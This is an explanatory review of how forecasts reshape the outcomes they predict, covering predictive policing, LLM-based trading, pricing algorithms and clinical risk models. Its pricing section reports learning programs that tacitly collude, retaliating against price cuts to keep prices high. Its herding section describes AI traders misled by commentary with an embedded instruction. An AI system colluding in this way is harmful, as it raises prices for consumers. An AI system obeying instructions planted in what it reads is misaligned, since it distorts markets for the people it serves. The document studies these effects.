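Police records cover only the crimes that police know about, so places they visit often are over-represented. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested how much this mattered for drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated how many drug users lived in each area by combining a national health survey with a computer-generated population that resembled the city's. Drug use seemed to be fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

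They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. Like models of earthquakes and their aftershocks, the algorithm gives each place a background rate of crime and raises the predicted rate there for a while after every recorded crime. For each day of 2011, it flagged the places with the highest predicted rates. Police who followed it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although both groups' estimated rates of drug use were about the same.

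Until then, the algorithm had only reproduced a bias in old records. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these crimes to its data. The predicted crime rates in targeted places then exceeded those elsewhere by a growing margin.

This was a simulation in which the 20% was an assumption, and no officer patrolled Oakland using its forecasts. Critics also objected that people don't always take drugs at home and that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. Kristian Lum answered them in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She wrote that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social events. She argued more convincingly that the feedback result doesn't depend on where drug users live, because extra records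 from targeted places would distort even a representative data set. The objection about the type of crime is harder to dismiss, since police discover most drug crime themselves but usually learn of a burglary from the victim. The Markup (2021) notes that independent tests of such software are rare because the companies haven't released their raw data.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduced the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds one red ball for each crime on record in A and one black ball for each in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. Crimes in the other district add no balls that day, because no officer is there to find them.

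Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either district, but the records start with three crimes in A and one in B. The officer goes to A 75% of the time, so the next recorded crime has a 75% chance of coming from A, which would raise A's share of the records to 4/5. It has a 25% chance of coming from B, which would lower A's share to 3/5. On average, A's share becomes

0.75 × 4/5 + 0.25 × 3/5 = 0.75.

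The same calculation applies after every later crime, so nothing pulls the share back towards the correct 50%. In any one city the share eventually settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution with the two starting counts as its parameters. With counts of three and one, A's share of the patrols has a 7 in 8 chance of settling above half.

A longer record makes the old imbalance harder to shift, whereas a larger sample normally brings an estimate closer to the truth. The two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime had 609 and 379 incidents. If crime in these areas were equal, the first would still very probably end up with between 58% and 65% of the patrols.

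A district with only slightly more crime than another can end up with nearly all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues proved that if the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B's share of patrols tends towards 100%. Its fair share, in proportion to those rates, would be 11/21, or about 52%.

This drift can be extremely slow. If both districts start with ten records and we ignore chance, B reaches 60% of patrols after about 1,400 recorded crimes, but 90% only after about 350 billion. Software that discards old records drifts much faster, because each new record counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn that lost 1% of its balls a day, using estimated rates of drug use in the two Oakland areas. Within 1,000 days the busier area got practically all the patrols, although its fair share was 57%.

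Their remedy is to discount the crimes that patrols find in places they often visit. Suppose A gets 90% of the patrols and the officer again finds a crime on 10% of visits to either district. In 1,000 days the officer records 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The police then discard 90% of A's new records and 10% of B's, which leaves nine from each. More generally, let s be A's share of patrols and λ the chance of finding a crime on one visit. The records that remain are in the ratio

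sλ<sub>A</sub>(1 − s) : (1 − s)λ<sub>B</sub>s = λ<sub>A</sub> : λ<sub>B</sub>.

The patrol shares cancel, so the urn can converge to the true ratio from any starting point. A police department could apply this filter without changing its forecasting software. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts varied around the true ratio, whereas without it they fluctuated wildly from run to run.

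The filter wastes data, discarding 82 of the 100 records in this example. It also works only if a visit reveals crime equally well in both districts. If officers search people more readily in A, the filter will count the extra arrests as extra crime.

Reports from residents also limit the drift, because they come in wherever the police happen to be. Ensign and colleagues emphasize that such reports don't remove the distortion, but under their own formula the remaining distortion can be small. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate, the district with the 11% crime rate ends up with 53.6% of the patrols instead of 52.4%. The runaway result therefore depends heavily on patrols being the only source of data. But residents of some districts may trust the police less and report fewer crimes, in which case patrols would be distributed according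 to reported crime rather than actual crime.

### A trial in Los Angeles

Los Angeles police tested the same type of algorithm between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in three divisions got a map marking 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or from a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, using crimes reported to the police, not arrests.

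Brantingham and Mohler, who had helped develop the algorithm, studied its effect on arrests with Valasik in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). They found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people accounted for 66% of the arrests studied on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days.

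But only about 6% of the arrests on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so division-wide totals are weak evidence about the patrols the algorithm directed. Police made 169 arrests inside the analysts' boxes and 326 inside the algorithm's, roughly twice as many. The algorithm's boxes also had more reported crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher. Black people made up 49% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 56% in the algorithm's. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial had too few arrests in the boxes to rule out a real difference of that size.

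The trial did not measure stops or searches that ended without an arrest. It could not show whether arrests were already biased, because it compared two ways of directing the same police force. It was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The maps alternated at random, so the algorithm and the analysts presumably worked from records that both kinds of patrol had helped produce. A slow drift in those records would have affected both methods and left little difference between them.

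The trial did find signs of a loop in the other direction. With an average amount of patrolling, reported crime fell by 7.4% under the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% under the analysts', though the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Because a burglary that a patrol prevents never enters the records, successful patrols make a place look safer, and the algorithm should start to send officers elsewhere.

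Patrols can confirm or undermine a forecast, depending on whether they add more records than they prevent. Suppose the residents of a district would report 100 burglaries, and patrols prevent seven and discover two that nobody would have reported. The records fall to 95, and so does the next forecast. With drug possession, residents might report only five offences, while patrols prevent one and find 40 more. The records then rise from 5 to 44. The Oakland simulations and the Los Angeles trial may both be right, because they dealt with different crimes.

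### Trading on headlines

In markets, the price itself responds to the forecast. Share prices often jump on news and then drift further in the same direction for a day or two as slower traders catch up. Someone who understands the news sooner can profit from the drift.

Suppose a company's shares cost $100 and good news makes them worth $110. Most traders grasp only part of the news, so the price first rises to $106 and reaches $110 two days later. Now some traders start to use a language model that reads the news correctly. If they have a share s of the influence on the first price, it becomes

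106(1 − s) + 110s = 106 + 4s.

Someone who buys at that price makes a profit of 4(1 − s) dollars before trading costs. The profit is almost $4 when hardly anyone uses the model and $1 when s reaches 75%, at which point a trading cost of $1 would cancel it. The model's estimate of the company's value is still correct, but the price already reflects that estimate, so a good reading of the news is no longer a valid cue to later price changes.

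Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, made a similar argument in a formal theory and looked for the effect in real prices. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, all published after the model's training data ended. GPT-4 rated each headline as good, bad or uncertain for the share price. For overnight news, they calculated the return from buying the shares with good news at the market open, betting against those with bad news, and closing both positions at the end of the day.

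The strategy gained an average of 0.34% a day before costs, mostly from the bets against shares with bad news. It replaced about 190% of the sum invested each day, so a cost of 0.20% per completed trade would take about 0.38% a day, more than the gain. At a cost of 0.10%, the strategy still more than doubled its money over the period.

Its performance declined over time. The table gives the annualized Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its variability. The standard errors are rough estimates based only on the length of each period.

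| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 |

The decline as a whole is probably real, although chance could easily explain the last step. The link to AI use is weaker, and Lopez-Lira and Tang call it only suggestive. More than half of the fall took place between late 2021 and 2022, and few traders could have been using ChatGPT or GPT-4 during most of it, because OpenAI released them in November 2022 and March 2023. Lopez-Lira and Tang note that an earlier model, GPT-3.5, came out in March 2022 and that investment firms' use of generative AI rose sharply that year. But market conditions also changed, and nobody measured which traders used a language model for which shares. The study used real headlines and prices but hypothetical trades, so it could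 not identify the cause of the decline.

### When traders use similar models

A strategy that gives a few players an advantage can make them lose when many use it. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) studies this with the minority game, in which every player picks one of two sides and the smaller side wins. Suppose 60% of the weaker players choose side A, and 80% of the stronger players foresee this and choose B. If a tenth of all players are strong, 56% of all players choose A, so B wins and most strong players win. If a quarter are strong, the sides are even. If 40% are strong, only 44% of all players choose A, so A wins and most strong players lose.

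In a small pilot with one pair of models, Chong and colleagues ran the game with 11 players, some using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A single Pro player had a small, uncertain advantage. Two or three had none, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite players. This reversal also appeared in a control where the strong players shared a rule that ignored the crowd, so it may have happened simply because the strong players acted alike. Giving each player a private random number that could have helped them spread out did not restore the advantage, and the players mostly did not use the number.

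How alike language models trade is therefore important. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models the same 64 invented market situations. They set aside the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and measured how closely the rest agreed. If this remaining part has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between models, the average over N models has a variance of

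σ²(1 − ρ)/N + ρσ².

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues put σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so ρ was about 0.48. With ρ that high, ten models cancel out one another's errors only about as well as two independent models would. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

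Ross and colleagues found that more capable models agreed with each other more. They compared only 21 pairs, all drawn from the same seven models, so the evidence is weaker than their significance tests suggest. In their simulated market, agreement helped when the information was good, and prices tracked the true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who acted at random. But when every AI trader read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary was unanimous and included an instruction to use the lower figure, which is rare in real news.

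Other experiments found less agreement. In *TrustTrade* (2026), trading agents that faced identical market conditions often made different decisions, though the agents also differed in their data and in how much they reasoned. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models copied others less than people did. None of the studies it reviewed applied the standard measures of herding to AI agents in live markets. The evidence on AI herding is therefore still mostly experimental, and it is unclear how often AI traders act similarly when real money is at stake.

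### Algorithms that keep prices high

Sellers can gain more by preserving a profitable pattern than by exploiting it as hard as they can. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two simple learning programs sell competing products in a simulated market. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price that each seller had charged. It kept a table with a score for every price in every such situation, 3,375 scores in all. After each round it updated the score of the price it had just used:

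new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the new situation).

Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight on future profit. At first the programs chose prices at random, then they relied more and more on those with the best scores.

The programs' profits reached 70% to 90% on a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The threat of retaliation seems to have kept prices high. When the researchers reduced δ to 0.35, so that future losses mattered less, the figure fell to 16%. With four sellers it was still 56%.

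Critics usually object that learning took too long and the market was too simple. In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits started to rise much earlier and that firms could train their programs in advance. But when they paired trained programs with new rivals, the gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to the old level. The gain fell below 60% in another test, where a competitor entered and left the market at random. The researchers did not test how the programs perform when several such complications occur at once, as they do in a real market.

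Some field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both appeared to have adopted the software but not if only one had. This is what one would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other. But the researchers could not inspect the programs and had to infer which stations used them from changes in how the stations set prices.

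The petrol stations and the share traders both face competitors, but a competitor's response affects them differently. A trader who spots an underpriced share can buy it and keep the profit even if everyone else follows a minute later. A station that undercuts its rival keeps the extra customers only until the rival responds, and software can respond within minutes. The faster rivals can match a price cut, the less a seller gains by making one, so high prices can last even when every seller knows that a lower price would attract customers.

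## Ways to detect and correct feedback

When a model's accuracy falls, the people who run it need to know why. Suppose a hospital's model gives a group of patients a 30% chance of returning within a month of discharge. Nurses phone the patients to check on them, and only 20% return. The patients may be healthier than those in the training data, or the calls may be preventing returns. The log of forecasts and outcomes looks the same either way. If the patients are healthier, the hospital should retrain the model on the new records, but if the calls are working, retraining would make the model underestimate the risk these patients face without them.

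### Varying the prediction

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes an experiment to test whether predictions affect outcomes. For each case, a coin toss decides which of two predictions people see, and the experimenter compares outcomes between the two groups. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the prediction must have affected them. The coin toss is needed because a working model gives high-risk labels to sicker patients, who would return to the hospital more often even if nobody saw the labels.

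Suppose the hospital labels 150 patients "high risk" and 150 "low risk" at random. Thirty of the first group return (20%) and 45 of the second (30%). If the labels had no effect, we would expect about 37.5 returns in each group. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from that expectation, is 4.0, just above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. The hospital can therefore conclude, with some caution, that a high-risk label prevents some returns.

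Gower-Winter and Krempl also worked out how many cases such a test needs. If the true rates in the two groups are p and q, the number per group is

N = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²].

This gives about 145 patients per group for rates of 20% and 30%, and nearly 3,200 for rates of 20% and 22%. With groups this size, a typical result just reaches the threshold, so the hospital would miss a real effect about half the time. To catch it four times out of five, the hospital would need roughly twice as many patients.

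In simulations, ten cases per group were enough when the two rates were very far apart, but 10,000 were not enough when the rates were almost equal. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for settings where a given number of cases isn't enough. They also added artificial effects to six real data sets, including records of loans and diabetes, and tested a tenth of each. The effects were harder to find where nearly everyone had the same outcome.

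They knew of no data set built to study how predictions affect outcomes, so for a real example they used data from a fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's data but not detectably in the women's. The men's effect was tiny, and they detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. This is a fair test of the statistics, but a position is not a forecast, so the results are weak evidence of how often forecasts change what people do.

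### What the test can miss

A positive result is easier to interpret than a negative one. The method compares averages, so if a high-risk label prevented returns among older patients and caused just as many among younger ones, the totals would match and the test would detect no effect. The hospital could test each age group separately, but that takes more patients. Some outcomes, such as loan defaults, also take years to appear. Staff must also take the random labels as seriously as real ones, which is hard if they know about the coin toss.

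The test also misses how people respond to a model's general rules. Suppose applicants buy a worthless certificate because they know a screening program rewards it. A firm that randomized the program's verdict on each applicant would find certificate buyers in both groups, since applicants buy the certificate before the verdict. To see this effect, the firm would have to use the program in some cities and not in others.

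Some methods are designed to detect feedback in systems already in use. Fybish and Susnjak describe one meant to distinguish drift caused by the model from other drift, but it requires deliberately misclassifying some incoming cases. Other methods use records that a deployed model has already influenced, and they rely on strong causal assumptions.

### Withholding forecasts from a control group

A less drastic experiment than giving false forecasts is to withhold the true ones for a random group of patients. The model still scores these patients, but staff don't see the scores. In the example above, the model forecast that 30% of patients would return, and 20% did where nurses saw the forecasts. If 27% of the hold-out group return, about three points of the ten-point error come from outside changes and seven from acting on the forecasts. The hospital can also retrain the model on the hold-out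 group without teaching it that treated patients were never in danger.

Health systems have run similar experiments. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually gets the model, but at randomly assigned times, so the clinics still waiting serve as the control group. *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* reports such a trial in Wales, where 32 general practices with 230,099 patients adopted a model that predicts emergency admissions. The model was meant to help doctors prevent admissions, but emergency admissions rose by 1%, time in hospital rose by 3%, and costs rose by £76 per patient. The forecasts apparently led doctors to send more people to hospital, an effect that could not have been detected from a log of the model's accuracy. Raldow, Raja and colleagues used the same design in 48 clinics in Los Angeles to test extra care for patients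 whom an AI model had flagged.

The comparison is weaker without random assignment. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study of 2,740 patients in which the software sent alerts in some hospital units and suppressed them in others. Differences between the units could explain part of any difference in outcomes.

However, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* points out that a randomized trial typically lasts a year or more, by which time developers may have replaced the model. The definition of the outcome can also change, as happened when new guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016. This is a good reason to keep trials short and repeat them after major updates, though a short trial can detect only large effects or outcomes that arrive quickly.

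### Whether withholding a forecast is ethical

If a forecast helps doctors, withholding it from those treating some patients, the hold-out group, seems wrong. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual defence of medical trials doesn't fully apply. Doctors may randomize a treatment when nobody knows whether it works. But once a model has proved useful, the hospital knows the hold-out group is missing a benefit, and if the model is useless, there is no reason to keep it. Asking for consent doesn't solve the problem, because volunteers differ from other patients and a model retrained on them may be less accurate for everyone else.

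However, patients also suffer if there is no hold-out group. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, argue that a hold-out group confines the harm to its own members, whereas the alternatives make forecasts worse for the whole population. They proved a version of this for risks that drift gradually. With a well-chosen hold-out group and sufficiently frequent updates, the total harm from inaccurate forecasts grows no faster than N<sup>2/3</sup>, where N is the number of patients. If the hospital never updates the model, or retrains it on patients whose care it has influenced, the harm grows at least in proportion to N. If the population were 1,000 times larger, the harm would grow about 100 times with the hold-out group and about 1,000 times under the alternatives. A sudden change in risk would break the guarantee, at least until the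 next update.

They illustrated the harm with a model that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that doctors can make less likely by prescribing aspirin. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best hold-out group would contain about 10,000 women. Their figures imply about 15 to 30 extra cases of pre-eclampsia in that group, while the model would prevent at least 600 cases overall compared with using no model. They didn't have the original patients' data and relied partly on synthetic records, so these numbers are rough. Even if the model prevents more cases overall, it is still an objection that 15 to 30 women would be harmed for the sake of later patients.

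Chislett and colleagues think that whether a hold-out group is defensible depends on the forecast. They find one defensible for a Scottish model that predicts emergency admissions over the next year, because the danger isn't immediate and doctors have much other information to use. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* supports this view, citing a review of 36 studies in which extra case management for vulnerable patients made no significant difference to deaths, costs or the use of care.

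For the Epic sepsis model, by contrast, Chislett and colleagues say that withholding alerts would be a gross violation of research ethics, since a missed case can kill within hours. That seems too strong when nobody has established that the model helps patients. Its first version missed two thirds of sepsis cases in Michigan, and a Thai trial of another sepsis model randomly withheld alerts. Chislett and colleagues also accept that doctors may be genuinely uncertain about a model when it is new. The best time for a randomized deployment is therefore at the start, before anyone knows that going without alerts harms the control group.

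### Changing people and learning about them

If a job centre trains the people most likely to stay unemployed and gets them all into work, its records can't show what would have happened to them without training. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as a general trade-off. The more a model changes the people it learns from, the weaker the guarantee that what it learns will hold for anyone else.

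Researchers have proved upper limits on how much worse a model can do on a whole population than on its training sample. The limits include one term for ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and another that grows with the share of the sample that changed in response to predictions. In the worst case, people's responses make the predictions accurate in the sample but inaccurate in the population. For example, a navigation company might test its app in San Francisco, where drivers do what it predicts, then release it across the Bay Area, where they do the opposite.

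Rodemann and colleagues illustrated the limits with German employment records. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had a change in at least one recorded feature two weeks later. If the changes were responses to a model's predictions, then with 95% confidence, a retrained model's error on the original population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.30. Sampling accounted for 0.01 of this bound and the changed records for 0.29.

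That limit is very loose. On the scale they used, always forecasting 50% gives an error of 0.69. A model with an error of 0.40 on its sample could therefore do as badly as that on the population without breaking the guarantee. The records also don't show which predictions, if any, the job centres used, so many of the 1,816 changes may have had nothing to do with a model.

Rodemann and colleagues then simulated a policy that trained between 1% and 50% of another 41,585 job seekers, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and assumed that everyone trained found a job. The upper limit on prediction error rose as the policy expanded. They conclude that predictions become less reliable as more people receive training, but the simulation shows only that the guarantee weakens. The actual error might have grown much less, or not at all.

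They advise keeping the first model, trained before any predictions could affect the data, and using later data only to estimate how strongly people respond to predictions. The proof assumes that the population changes only because of those predictions. When a recession came, a job centre that followed this advice would still be using a model trained in better times. A hold-out group avoids this problem, because the centre can keep learning from people whose job training didn't depend on the model, but those people may miss training that would have helped them.

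### Comparing the corrections

Once developers know what kind of shift they face, they can choose a correction. The table shows the best evidence for each.

| Correction | Main support | Shift it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent updating | Field results in flu forecasting | Exogenous |
| Data from before deployment | Proofs and laboratory experiments | Endogenous |
| Cues that are costly to fake | Theory and field data from one job market | Endogenous, when people game the cues |
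| Falling back on a simple rule | Field results in flu forecasting | Exogenous, especially sudden |
| A more predictable environment | Argument and examples | Both, within the controlled area |

Frequent updating works well for flu forecasts. But where forecasts affect outcomes, repeated retraining may never stabilize, and in the simulation of hospital admissions it made models worse. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* warns that data from any patient whose care a model influenced may be unsuitable for training later models.

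Old data protect against model collapse, but developers who rely on them can miss real changes in the world. Developers who can't run a hold-out group could keep the old data and check them against the few recent cases that the model is unlikely to have influenced, though these cases may be unusual in other ways.

Using cues that are hard to fake helps when people change their features to please a model. On Freelancer.com, a worker's reputation still predicted good work after AI had made cover letters uninformative. Nobody has tested whether an AI screener restricted to such cues stays accurate for longer. Fybish and Susnjak discuss a related idea, using only cues that cause the outcome. Applicants who learn to program to impress a screener become better programmers, which buying a worthless certificate wouldn't achieve. This works only if the model doesn't also affect the outcome directly,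 as happens when a bank charges risky borrowers more. Rewriting a model's instructions is easier than changing its cues, but it removed only part of AI judges' preference for AI-written résumés.

In Fractal's interview *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, Gigerenzer advises keeping away from current AI in uncertain situations and relying on human judgment and simple rules. The recent flu comparisons are evidence against such a general ban. A simple rule is more convincing as a temporary replacement for a model after a sudden shift, when the model has no data from the new conditions. Someone still has to notice the shift and decide when to switch back, and the flu comparisons didn't test that.

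Simple rules can also produce feedback. In the earlier example of a shop whose forecasts grew without limit, a manager who just used last week's sales as the forecast would get the same growth as one who kept retraining a model. A rule that ignores the records, such as dividing police patrols equally between districts, can't be influenced by its own effects, but it also ignores real differences in crime.

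The remaining option is to change the environment to suit the model. Gigerenzer expects this to happen with self-driving cars. He doubts that cars will ever drive safely everywhere without human backup, but notes that some already drive themselves within restricted areas. He argues that cities will need stable surroundings and more predictable people to benefit from these cars, and may eventually ban human drivers. This is a forecast, and it isn't based on a trial. The reasoning fits ecological rationality well, since changing either a rule or its environment can make the two match. But much of the burden would fall on people who would rather drive themselves.

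Hospitals could fix in advance what doctors do for each risk score. Developers could then account for the effect of treatment much more easily, because they would know who got it and why. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues mention this option but note that it takes decisions away from doctors, who often have information about a patient that the model lacks. In Britain, fixing the response to each score would also bring the model under the rules for medical devices, which is one reason developers there often offer risk scores as information only.
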